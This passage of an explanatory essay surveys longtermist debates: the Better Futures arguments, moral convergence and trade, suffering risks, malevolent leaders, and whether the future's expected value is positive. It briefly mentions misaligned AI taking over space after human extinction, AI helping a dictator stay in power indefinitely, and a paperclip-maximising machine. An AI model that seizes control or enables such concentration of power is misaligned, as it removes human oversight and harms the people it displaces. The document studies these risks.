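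In the statistical version of the model, each of $N$ independent factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the average future is worth $2^{-N}$. With five factors, that is about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one that beats 999 in 1,000 is worth 0.48.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that MacAskill understates what follows if the future's value depends on many independent factors. With hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth $10^{-20}$ of a near-best one, and work on Flourishing would probably matter more than work on survival even if it hardly ever succeeded. But the value of the best *feasible* future falls too. With 100 independent factors, the average future is worth about $10^{-30}$, and the best one in ten thousand is worth only about ten times as much. A future that scores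 close to 1 on every factor has practically no chance of happening, so it is the wrong benchmark.

The assumption of independence is more doubtful. The same society, with the same institutions, makes all of these decisions, so a wise society might get most of them right. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, the average future is worth one-sixth, more than five times as much as it is under independence. The product model shows how a few mistakes could ruin a future, but not how often people would make them.

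### Which moral views make the target narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts few likely futures as mostly great, and "easygoing" if it counts many. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy, though the reasons differ from view to view.

On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. If the best use of matter and energy is many times better than a typical use, achieving most of the possible value also requires people to find that best use and devote most of those galaxies to it.

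Views with an upper limit on value behave in practice like linear views if the limit applies to the whole universe and the universe contains many alien civilisations. Humanity's contribution is then tiny, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight, so these views are harder to satisfy than they first appear.

If the limit applies only to what humanity contributes, the result depends on whether one subtracts the bads from the goods before or after applying the limit. Take $f(x) = x/(1+x)$, which rises towards 1 without reaching it, and compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad.

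- Subtracting first gives $f(9) = 0.90$ for the larger future and $f(5) = 0.83$ for the smaller, so the larger one is better.
- Applying the limit separately gives $f(10) - f(1) = 0.41$ for the larger future and still 0.83 for the smaller, so the smaller one is twice as good.

The separate method is extremely sensitive to bads. If one solar system of flourishing gets halfway to the upper limit on value, one solar system of misery gets halfway to an equal lower limit. A single solar system of misery could therefore spoil a civilisation that filled every galaxy within reach.

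Subtracting the bad from the good first produces an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe. It implies that a million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad are together worth nothing, and that adding one common-sense utopia would make the whole future mostly great.

Linear views also lead to a strange result, since they rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this can seem fanatical. A reader who finds it harder to accept than the previous result has a reason to keep an easygoing view.

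Someone unsure which view is right might average the values that the views assign to a future. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. Weighting the three views equally gives about 0.53, which just counts as mostly great. This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. This method implies that the discovery should have cut the weight of the unbounded view by a factor of a billion, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider absurd. They think the better methods give unbounded views more influence, at least when every option is better than extinction.

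### Will people come to agree?

People often achieve outcomes that would be unlikely by chance when they aim for them. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but there are plenty of aeroplanes because engineers design them to fly. So it matters what people in the future will aim for.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's sequel, starts with the most hopeful answer, which is that most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. It calls this WAM-convergence, for "widespread, accurate, and motivational". WAM-convergence needs people who want to do whatever is best and would change course if they found they had been wrong. Someone who would keep fighting poverty whatever they learned about ethics is committed to a cause instead. A surprising number of early readers thought that under good conditions even a global dictator would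 probably come to hold the correct view and act on it.

People already agree on a lot, including the value of health, wealth and freedom, which is one reason for hope, but this agreement may not last. Those things are useful for almost any purpose, so people may disagree once they have enough of them and have to decide what to use them for. Some of the agreement also comes from conformity. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may be close now only because they haven't had time to move apart.

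Past moral progress is another reason for optimism. Most people now reject slavery, and even dictatorships pretend to be democracies. Forethought replies that modern people, judging history by their own values, were bound to see progress. The trend may also depend on conditions that won't last, such as the economy's need for skilled workers, which favours liberal societies. Much of the progress happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

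This reply is strong against the idea that progress is automatic, but weaker against the view that people ended slavery partly because the arguments against it were good, since good arguments could work again.

Superintelligent AI might settle moral questions that philosophers haven't resolved. It could certainly correct factual mistakes, which cause much moral disagreement. But its advice would help only if people wanted it, and politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. Even a sincere listener might be unable to follow the AI's reasoning, a difficulty Forethought compares to that of explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

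Abundance should eventually lead very rich people to spend most of their money on others, because a tenth house adds less to a person's life than the first, while saving a thousandth child matters as much as saving the first. Today's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only around $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. Altruism also isn't the only desire without a limit, since someone might want to collect ever more galaxies or build ever more shrines to themselves. Patient altruists might still come to own more of the world by saving while others spend, but patient egoists and fanatics can save too.

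### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

Moral realism holds that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks. Forethought's main argument against convergence covers both the case where moral realism is true and the case where it is false. If it is true, people with superintelligent help might well discover the correct moral claims. But the truth could be very far from what people now want, and they might learn it and not care. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they might avoid learning the truth, as some people avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity.

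If there is no such truth, and the best future for each person is the one they would choose after ideal reflection, the gap between morality and motivation mostly disappears, but there is little reason to expect people to agree. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They could also reflect differently, for instance by giving different weight to simplicity and to their first intuitions. Shared human nature is far too vague to settle such details.

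The strength of this second half of the argument depends on how small the target is. If people's ideal futures can differ in detail and still be nearly as good by one another's standards, rough agreement is enough. The first half depends on a guess that the moral truth would seem alien, which nobody can check in advance. Forethought accepts that convergence is more likely if moral realism is true.

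In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a disagreement that has already begun between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who hope for "worthy successors" that may be nothing like us. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they could disagree deeply about what should come next.

Even universal agreement might not be enough. Forethought lists several blockers:

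- Humanity might go extinct first.
- Competition and selection might shape the future without anyone choosing it.
- Some false belief might spread so well, and discourage doubt so effectively, that people could never get rid of it.
- An early decision might become irreversible before people knew enough to make it well.

### Trading with people who disagree

Forethought is more hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different moral views make an exchange that each thinks improves the world. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob could agree to recycle in return for Annie agreeing to stop littering. Both would then think the world is better.

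The possible gains from trade are much larger when people want different parts of the universe. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and need only the Milky Way for it, while a minority of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the minority controls 1% of everything and nobody trades, it gets about 1% of what it wants. But it could offer the majority its share of the Milky Way in return for the majority's share of the other galaxies, which the majority hardly values. Each side would then have nearly everything it wanted.

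The future can go well even if the correct moral view doesn't prevail, but some people with power must hold it (Forethought has in mind at least one in a million), and the others must want things that take few resources to provide. Sometimes the same resources can satisfy both groups. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise.

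Trade achieves much less when both sides want as many resources as possible for different purposes. If the 99% wanted to fill every galaxy with shrines, the utilitarians would have little to offer and would end up with about their original 1%. Trade can be even harder between groups with similar views. For example, two groups that worship different gods may have less to exchange with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

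It therefore matters how many of the people who want unlimited resources hold the correct view. Forethought guesses that altruists will be roughly ten times as common among these people as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would still make up only one in a hundred of the people competing for galaxies.

### What defeats the trade

Threats are the most serious danger. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob pays her. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Carrying out a threat can destroy a lot of value with little effort, and people with good values may be less willing to make threats. Forethought admits that it hasn't studied the problem closely. There is little public work on it, partly because discussing threats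 could encourage them.

A majority can also block a trade by outlawing something it only mildly dislikes but a minority values more than anything else. People who would settle for a comfortable life today may want galaxies once they are rich, so some bargains would require smaller concessions if made early.

When power is concentrated, fewer people are able to trade with each other, and it is less likely that any of them will come to hold the correct moral view. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to hold it. If a thousand people chosen at random control the future, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. If ten people control it, the chance is 1%. The real chance could be lower, since people who seize power aren't a random sample.

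AI could make such a seizure easier by replacing the soldiers, officials and workers rulers have always needed, any of whom might refuse an order. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a dictator who first secures power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and by then has AI that can keep him in power indefinitely. It recommends spreading power among the institutions that will govern advanced AI, so that no single country or company dominates. MacAskill also lists preventing concentration of power among the promising ways to improve Flourishing.

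The table gives Forethought's verdicts on whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future. They depend on which moral view is correct and on whether anyone carries out threats on a meaningful scale.

| The correct moral view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit; bads subtracted first and not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit; bads subtracted first but weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
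| Value has an upper limit; goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and the total may be zero or negative | Likely |
| No upper limit; bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely if rivals want the same resources | Doubtful |
| No upper limit; bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Doubtful |

Preventing threats changes the conclusion in the second and third rows, so Forethought thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent them, even if that requires some sacrifice. It also recommends giving at least a small share of resources to easily satisfied views, because this could achieve nearly everything that is valuable according to those views.

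These arguments changed MacAskill's estimate of Flourishing, the future's expected value given survival. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put it at less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade moved him closer to 10%, and further analysis brought him down to between 5% and 10%. The change makes a large difference to priorities. If the chance of survival is 80%, making the surviving futures perfect would be worth about 400 times as much as eliminating every threat to survival when Flourishing is 1%, 76 times as much when it is 5%, and 36 times as much when it is 10%, the figure in his original illustration.

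### If nobody aims at the best future

People might reach a great future without aiming at it, but Forethought doubts that self-interest would produce value in general as well as it has produced wealth. People became much richer by trading for their own benefit, though hardly anyone set out to make the whole world rich. But they have little selfish reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and they may have one to create miserable lives that do.

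*"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* makes a similar argument from history. Trade has improved the lives of those who can take part, but it has done nothing for people who don't exist yet, and factory farming has made many animals' lives much worse. Concern for others may have spread mainly when the powerful could gain by trading with the people they had excluded. People also often fail to act on their values. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32% of respondents thought animals should have the same rights as people, but only 5% were vegetarian.

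A disappointing future is one in which humanity avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never comes close to its potential. For example, ten billion people might live comfortably on Earth until the sun expands, while wild animals go on suffering. According to the essay, such futures are about as likely as existential catastrophes, to within a factor of ten, and nearly as bad compared with what humanity could have achieved.

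One of its calculations overstates the case for preventing confinement to Earth. It assumes that humanity is equally likely to die out, to stay on Earth, or to populate the galaxy and create a trillion times as much value as it would on Earth. The essay claims that ruling out confinement to Earth is then a trillion times better than ruling out extinction. This is true only if everyone saved from extinction would have stayed on Earth. If half of the surviving civilisations would populate the galaxy, as the original odds imply, preventing extinction is worth half as much as preventing confinement to Earth. In its more cautious practical conclusion, the essay guesses that extra work on existential risk still does more good, because disappointing futures are harder to prevent.

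### Are most futures either great or worthless?

If nearly every surviving future were excellent, none of this would matter much. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, only the probability of existential catastrophe matters, and Forethought argues that following the rule can do harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that terrorists with biological weapons will kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but would also permanently entrench more authoritarian rule, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. The difference that an action makes to expected value has two parts:

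$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

$P$ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and $K$ is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript $x$ stands for taking the action, and $b$ for doing nothing useful. If $K_b$ is 1, the world government adds 0.01 by making catastrophe less likely and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse if humanity avoids catastrophe, for a net loss of 0.04. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because that rule counts only the increase in $P$.

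The rule would be safe if the second part were always negligible. Bostrom has suggested that it may be, because likely futures might be either very good or very bad, with little in between. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy and considers three arguments for it.

Perhaps any fairly good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. The doubts about convergence all apply to this idea. For example, a dictator who lives forever could learn what is good and ignore it.

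Value may have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. The limit would have to be high enough that today's world falls well short of it, but low enough that most futures come close to it. If badness has no matching limit, bad futures could still vary enormously in how bad they are.

The third argument is that the best use of resources may be so much better than all the others that any future without it is worth almost nothing. People's reports of their most intense experiences offer some support. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But the perceived strength of light and sound grows much more slowly than its physical cause, and the same may be true of pleasure. Forethought remains agnostic about the argument.

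Even if the third argument is right, different groups might divide up space. If a tenth of the galaxies went to people who used them in the best way and the rest produced almost nothing of value, the future would be worth about a tenth of the maximum. Any other fraction is possible, and people could change the fraction slightly by changing who gets a share. This is Forethought's best argument, because it works even if one use of resources is vastly better than all others. A defender of maxipok could still count the one-tenth future as an existential catastrophe, so the dispute is partly about definitions.

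### Can anyone improve the future on purpose?

A large problem may be a bad one to work on if nobody knows how to solve it. The forum writer Davidmanheim (2025) made this objection in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, some months before the *Better Futures* essays appeared. Researchers know the most likely sources of existential risk and some ways to reduce them, or at least to avoid causing them, but the futures that might follow survival are open-ended and poorly explored. An action that helps in one of these futures could do harm in another, and nobody knows how likely each is. There is also very little evidence about how to guide a civilisation over centuries.

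One reply was that reformers have often improved the future by changing the laws and customs of their own time, such as by abolishing slavery or winning votes for women. This is good evidence that people can improve the next century. Another reply was that people might build powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, and that these agents would then shape the future predictably. Davidmanheim answered that making such agents safe is already central to work on existential risk, and that powerful agents with simple goals would almost guarantee a terrible outcome.

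MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that progress may not be tractable. This objection is weaker against some proposals than others. The case for sharing power widely doesn't depend on knowing what the best future looks like, because a billion people are more likely than ten to include someone who does know. Deciding which values to give an AI is much harder, because the wrong values could last as long as the right ones.

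A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* suggested that if people will probably miss the best future anyway, they might do better to improve society steadily from where it is, as a crew might improve their ship instead of steering for one distant island. Moorhouse agreed that the island image is misleading in some ways. He also had some sympathy with the worry that aiming for a great future could justify reckless gambles, such as giving one group all the power and hoping it chooses well. He treats the chance of a great future as a useful guide to expected value, not as something to maximise regardless of the consequences.

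He hopes that both approaches will mostly recommend the same things, such as preventing concentrated power. But they could still conflict. The philosopher Gerald Gaus has pointed out that the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best possible society. For instance, a country might become richer and calmer by silencing a few unpopular minorities, one of which might have held the correct moral view.

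## What could make a surviving future worse than none

In arguing for improving the future, MacAskill assumes that the average surviving future is worth more than nothing. If it isn't, the first task is to make the future less bad rather than to secure survival.

Researchers who take seriously the possibility that a surviving future could be worse than none worry most about suffering risks, or s-risks, in which suffering would far exceed all suffering on Earth so far. This could happen even if humanity flourished. For example, the citizens of a rich galactic civilisation might live wonderful lives while their economy depended on trillions of other minds that suffered.

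### Risk factors for enormous suffering

Tobias Baumann, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, avoids starting from stories about how such a future might come about, because he finds individual scenarios "highly speculative". He borrows the idea of a risk factor from disaster prevention. A weak government doesn't cause an earthquake, but it leaves people less able to respond to one. Ord's risk factors change only the probability of a catastrophe, while Baumann's can also make one more severe. He discusses four:

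- **Advanced technology.** Nobody could cause suffering on an astronomical scale without it, and settling space would multiply the number of beings who could suffer. Baumann thinks technology raises the stakes but isn't bad in itself.
- **Too little effort to prevent s-risks.** Powerful people may not care about the victims, or may not notice the problem in time.
- **Weak security and law enforcement.** Some people want to hurt others, and somebody has to be able to stop them.
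- **Polarisation and diverging values.** Groups that have little in common find it harder to compromise, so their conflicts are more likely to escalate.

Baumann expects the worst outcomes where several factors coincide, because each does its full damage only alongside the others. A sadist with primitive tools can hurt only a limited number of people, and a careful, united society might use powerful tools without hurting anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an s-risk is 0.1% when all four factors are good, and that each bad factor multiplies it by five. One bad factor raises the chance to 0.5%, two to 2.5%, three to 12.5% and all four to 62.5%. When all four are bad, fixing any one of them removes 50 percentage points of risk, so people could start with the easiest one without knowing which scenario they were preventing.

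The assumption that the factors multiply doesn't always hold. For example, strong law enforcement protects people from a lone sadist but makes things worse if a sadist runs the government.

### Leaders who enjoy cruelty

A cruel ruler could make several of these factors worse at once. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe such people using four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

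- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with no interest in morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, without empathy or guilt.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain.

Everyone falls somewhere on these scales, and people who score high on one tend to score high on the others. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people with extreme scores, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

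Malevolent people may be more likely than others to become leaders, partly because many of them crave power and fame. Revolutions and lawless states also favour them, since rivals who hesitate to betray or murder are at a disadvantage. Malevolent people can be hard to recognise. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Harry Truman believed that Stalin would keep his agreements. Psychologists have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, so they know more about the impulsive ones who get caught than about patient ones with good self-control, who are probably more dangerous.

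Once in power, such a leader might start wars, ignore warnings about a dangerous technology, or make threats and carry them out. In Althaus and Baumann's worst case, a Hitler or Stalin has obedient AI and can upload his mind to a computer, so he never dies and nobody is left to restrain him.

The historical evidence for this is suggestive but weak, as Althaus and Baumann admit. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Extremist ideology and political instability may also explain the atrocities better than the leaders' personalities do. Althaus and Baumann reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. The comparison is imperfect, because both men governed a country whose ruling party remembered Stalin's purges and had good reason not to repeat them.

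Althaus and Baumann recommend stable democracy and checks on power as safeguards, but note that many people already work on these. Their more unusual proposal is to develop tests of malevolence that a clever liar couldn't cheat, perhaps using assessments by former colleagues or measurements of how the brain responds to other people's pain. Governments could then screen candidates for the most powerful jobs, much as they now investigate people who will handle secrets. Screening would be especially important for anyone whose brain will be the model for the first digital people, or whose judgements will train a powerful AI.

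Even a good test for malevolence would wrongly flag many people. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 candidates are malevolent and that the test is right 95% of the time. It would catch 95 of the 100 malevolent candidates but also flag 495 of the 9,900 others, so 84% of the people it flagged would not be malevolent. A government could also fake the results to discredit its opponents.

Althaus and Baumann also think that if parents ever choose embryos for their likely intelligence or personality, it would be important to select against extreme psychopathy and sadism. But they don't advocate genetic enhancement, and they consider public campaigning for this kind of selection premature. A regime might use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness.

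*Risks from malevolent actors*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the problem as "sometimes recommended". The organisation thinks work on it could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer good opportunities than in its top priority areas.

### Why intentions might favour a good future

The rarity of sadists is a large part of the optimistic case that Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz made in their 2018 paper, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They assume that what matters is the total welfare of all beings who can feel. Nearly all those beings would live in futures where humanity settles space, so they concentrate on those futures.

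It is unclear whether extending today's world across the galaxy would be better than having no future at all. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. But most farmed animals live on factory farms, probably in misery, and wild animals, which vastly outnumber both groups, often die young and painfully. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, total welfare is positive if they weight each creature by its number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number. The square root gives animals with few neurons more weight, so an animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a hundredth as much as a human instead of a ten-thousandth.

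They put more trust in an argument about what powerful future agents will want. They compare these agents' preferences with the moral preferences we would have after long and careful reflection. The two could be parallel, so that future agents value what we would value; orthogonal, so that they care about things to which we are indifferent; or anti-parallel, so that they seek exactly what we would want to prevent.

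Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that future agents who reflect on morality are likely to end up with values at least partly parallel to ours, since they would be better informed and have more time to think. Agents who don't reflect would probably drift towards orthogonal preferences, meaning ones unrelated to our values, because there are vastly more of these than preferences exactly opposed to our values. A machine that cared only about making paperclips might destroy happy people to get their atoms, but it would not object to their being happy.

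Future agents will probably put far more resources into deliberately creating good things than into deliberately creating bad ones. The future could be good in expectation even if most possible futures are not, as long as the good ones contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue. This is plausible if people in the good futures aim directly at what is valuable, while the harm in most bad futures is only a side effect.

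But enormous suffering can also arise as a side effect. People developed factory farming because they wanted cheap meat, and the animals suffer as a result. Future agents might create vast numbers of minds as tools, such as sentient robots, or simulated people for experiments or entertainment. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that these minds could greatly outnumber their creators, but argue that even a little concern for them would help a lot, because designers could probably remove most of the suffering while keeping most of the productivity.

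They also think that a mind designed purely for happiness would produce far more welfare per unit of energy than one built as a tool. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, but only part of that supports conscious experience, and very little goes to the most intense moments. A small amount of deliberate kindness could therefore outweigh a great deal of careless harm, unless intense suffering is much easier to produce than intense happiness.

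### Whether pleasure and pain cost the same

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argues that they probably cost the same. He imagines advanced computer hardware arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible for each unit of energy, which he calls hedonium, and its opposite, dolorium, which produces as much pain as possible. If a civilisation spent a meaningful share of its resources on either, ordinary human and animal lives would hardly affect the total. The net amount of pleasure would be roughly

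$$hH - dD$$

where $h$ and $d$ are the amounts of energy that go into hedonium and dolorium, and $H$ and $D$ are the pleasure and pain that each unit of energy produces.

Shulman's default assumption is that $H = D$, because pleasure and pain seem to need the same equipment, such as memory and links to decision-making. If he is right, the total is positive whenever future agents make more hedonium than dolorium, and he thinks "even quite weak benevolence" might be enough for that.

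The worst pains that people know do seem stronger than the best pleasures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz pass on three explanations from Shulman, all of which depend on evolution:

- Animals escape from pain quickly but prolong pleasure, so a painful event has to be more intense to teach them as much.
- One injury can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much.
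- Boredom protects animals from repeating a pleasure that has stopped being useful. An animal that never tired of eating would have fewer offspring.

An engineer who designed a mind from scratch wouldn't face any of these constraints.

One commenter on Shulman's post objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful mental states might outnumber pleasant ones too. Shulman answered that evolution produced the link between pain and damage, and that artificial minds need not copy it. His answer removes one reason to expect an asymmetry between pain and pleasure, but it isn't evidence of symmetry, and nobody has built the artificial minds that could provide such evidence.

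Knutsson (2017) accepts that engineers could create beings with more intense pleasures and pains than any human has felt, but disputes that the two would be symmetric. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* gives a more basic reason to doubt the symmetry, which is that pleasure may be mostly relief from some need or discomfort. If so, a perfectly contented mind would have nothing further to gain, and the worst agony would have no positive counterpart. People who have enjoyed a piece of music without first feeling deprived of it have some reason to doubt this theory, though its defenders might reply that these listeners had been mildly restless without noticing.

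Even if $H$ and $D$ are equal, $h$ and $d$ may be linked. Another commenter pointed out that a group that wants to fill space with happiness gives its rivals a reason to threaten it with misery. If no powerful group cared about happiness or suffering, such threats would be pointless, but nobody would make much hedonium either. Natural selection may also work against both, since groups that spend their energy on bliss expand more slowly than groups that spend it on expanding. In that case, the minds that agents create as tools would matter after all.

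### Minds without power

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, asks whether the beings who can suffer will also be able to protect themselves. If they can, self-interest will prevent much of the harm, because they will leave or fight back when their lives are bad. Otherwise, their welfare depends on whether somebody else cares about them. Anthis expects many of these beings to be small, strange and politically powerless.

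This adds to Forethought's doubts about relying on past moral progress, since digital minds, like farmed animals, may have no vote and nothing to trade. Anthis also doubts that happiness has risen with income. In an American survey that began in 1972, reported happiness hardly changed, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Factory farming is the most important present example for both sides, and Anthis shows that it can support opposite conclusions. Nobody set out to make animals suffer, which fits Brauner and Grosse-Holz's view that people seldom want harm for its own sake. But people could end factory farming and choose not to, so in another sense the harm is intentional. Either way, people's good intentions towards other humans have not prevented this suffering.

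A natural response is to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, which advocates call moral circle expansion. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) recommends this as a way to improve the far future, because a lack of moral concern could harm an astronomical number of beings. But the phrase can mean several things, and *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* warns that some kinds of expansion may be much more valuable than others. People can sympathize with beings without giving them legal protection, and concern for chickens may not extend to software minds without faces. If moral trade works as Forethought hopes, a minority that cared about such minds might be able to secure decent treatment for them by offering others something in return, unless threats undermined the deal.

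Anthis scored 23 arguments (six for a positive value, six for a negative one and eleven that could go either way) and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. It was almost never highly positive. These percentages show how much the answer depends on whose scores he used and how he combined them, not how likely good and bad futures are, and Anthis advises readers to treat them with great caution. He concludes only that the expected value of the future is not highly positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is probably positive on most views that focus on welfare, but very uncertain.

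### One forecast, two verdicts

People who agree on what the future will contain can still disagree about whether it is worth having. The table shows three possible futures and two forecasts, all with invented numbers.

| Who shapes the future | Happiness | Suffering | Hopeful forecast | Gloomy forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent agents | 100 | 5 | 60% | 40% |
| Indifferent agents | 20 | 20 | 30% | 30% |
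| Cruel agents | 5 | 100 | 10% | 30% |

The hopeful forecast implies 66.5 units of expected happiness and 19 of expected suffering. The gloomy one implies 47.5 and 38. If each unit of suffering counts $w$ times as much as a unit of happiness, the future's expected value is

$$EV = E[\text{happiness}] - w \times E[\text{suffering}]$$

| Weight on suffering ($w$) | Hopeful forecast | Gloomy forecast |
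|---|---|---|
| 1 | +47.5 | +9.5 |
| 2 | +28.5 | −28.5 |
| 10 | −123.5 | −332.5 |

The hopeful forecast turns negative if suffering is given a weight above 3.5, and the gloomy one turns negative at any weight above 1.25. Two people who both accept the hopeful forecast will therefore disagree about whether the future would be better than none if one gives suffering a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 10. That disagreement is moral, and no discovery about the future would settle it. Two people who both use a weight of 2 will also disagree if they accept different forecasts, but evidence about how powerful agents behave could lead them to agree.

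Some philosophers hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. They judge a possible future only by how much suffering it contains.

In practice the two kinds of disagreement are harder to separate, because happiness and suffering have no natural units. Anthis and Paez observe that when people imagine trading days of intense pleasure for days of intense pain, the pain tends to seem larger. That might show that the pain is more intense, which is a claim about minds, or that people give it more moral weight. Shulman suspects a third explanation, that people are biased because nobody has experienced pleasure as strong as hedonium's. Someone who thinks pain takes a tenth of the resources to produce that pleasure does will often reach the same conclusion as someone who thinks pain matters ten times as much. Experiments on artificial minds could change only the first person's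 opinion.

### What to do about an uncertain sign

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give some weight, but not much, to the argument that it is safest to survive now and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. They show why with made-up numbers. On a moral view that focuses on preventing bad things, they value a future under indifferent agents at −100 and one under good agents at −10. On a balanced view, the same futures are worth −5 and +100. If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good agents who discovered that settling space was bad would call it off, turning the −10 into 0 and raising the average to −1.25. Indifferent agents would not call it off, so the −100 would remain. Anthis makes a similar objection, that the argument is circular because it answers the fear that humanity will choose badly by assuming that humanity will choose well.

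Human extinction might not leave the universe empty. Another species or an alien civilisation could settle the same space, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect its values to be further from ours than our descendants' would be. Suppose somebody thinks a human future is worth −10, an empty universe is worth 0, and extinction leaves a 50% chance of a replacement worth −20. Extinction then also has an expected value of −10, so they have no reason to prefer it.

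If misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from its makers' intentions) caused the extinction, it would probably take over the space itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a future based on human values would be preferable on nearly all moral views. According to Anthis, which future is better is much less clear for people who care only about total suffering. Brian Tomasik and Lukas Gloor have explored this comparison. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, also argues that the value of preventing extinction depends on how it would happen.

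The cause of extinction also matters because some causes can be more likely to end the worlds that would have turned out worst. *Which World Gets Saved* explains this by imagining that human psychology is either fundamentally peaceful or fundamentally violent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that humanity is peaceful and has a future worth +100, and a 10% chance that it is violent and has a future worth −300. The average is +60, so deflecting an asteroid is good. Now suppose that world war would end 50% of violent worlds but only 1% of peaceful ones. About 85% of the worlds saved by preventing such a war would be violent, and the average value of all the saved worlds would be about −239.

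The possibility that a violent humanity would make the future worse than extinction is no reason to be relaxed about nuclear war if most such wars would leave survivors, because that violent humanity would then continue in a poorer and more frightened world. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues on similar grounds that reducing extinction risk could be good even if the future is worse than extinction, because efforts to reduce that risk also prevent smaller catastrophes, which he expects to make the future worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing those smaller catastrophes does about half as much long-term good as preventing extinction.

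Some writers call values downside-focused if, given what people know about the world, acting on them mainly means making bad outcomes less likely. People can hold such values without giving suffering extra moral weight, for example because they think misery is easier to prevent than happiness is to create. Gloor and others have asked what people with these values should work on. Preventing extinction is rarely their top priority, since they have more reason to study the worst ways AI could go wrong, keep cruel people out of power, reduce the chance that anyone carries out a threat, and secure some protection for minds that can't protect themselves.

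These arguments give downside-focused people no reason to obstruct work against extinction, let alone to hasten extinction. An attempt at mass destruction would be monstrous, and it would be far more likely to cause a catastrophe with survivors than extinction. Even milder sabotage would set people with different values against each other, which is one of Baumann's risk factors. Most of what downside-focused people want, including peace between major powers and safe AI, also appeals to people who expect the future to be wonderful, so the two groups can work together on it without first agreeing on whether the future will be good or bad overall.

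## How societies absorb and recover from shocks

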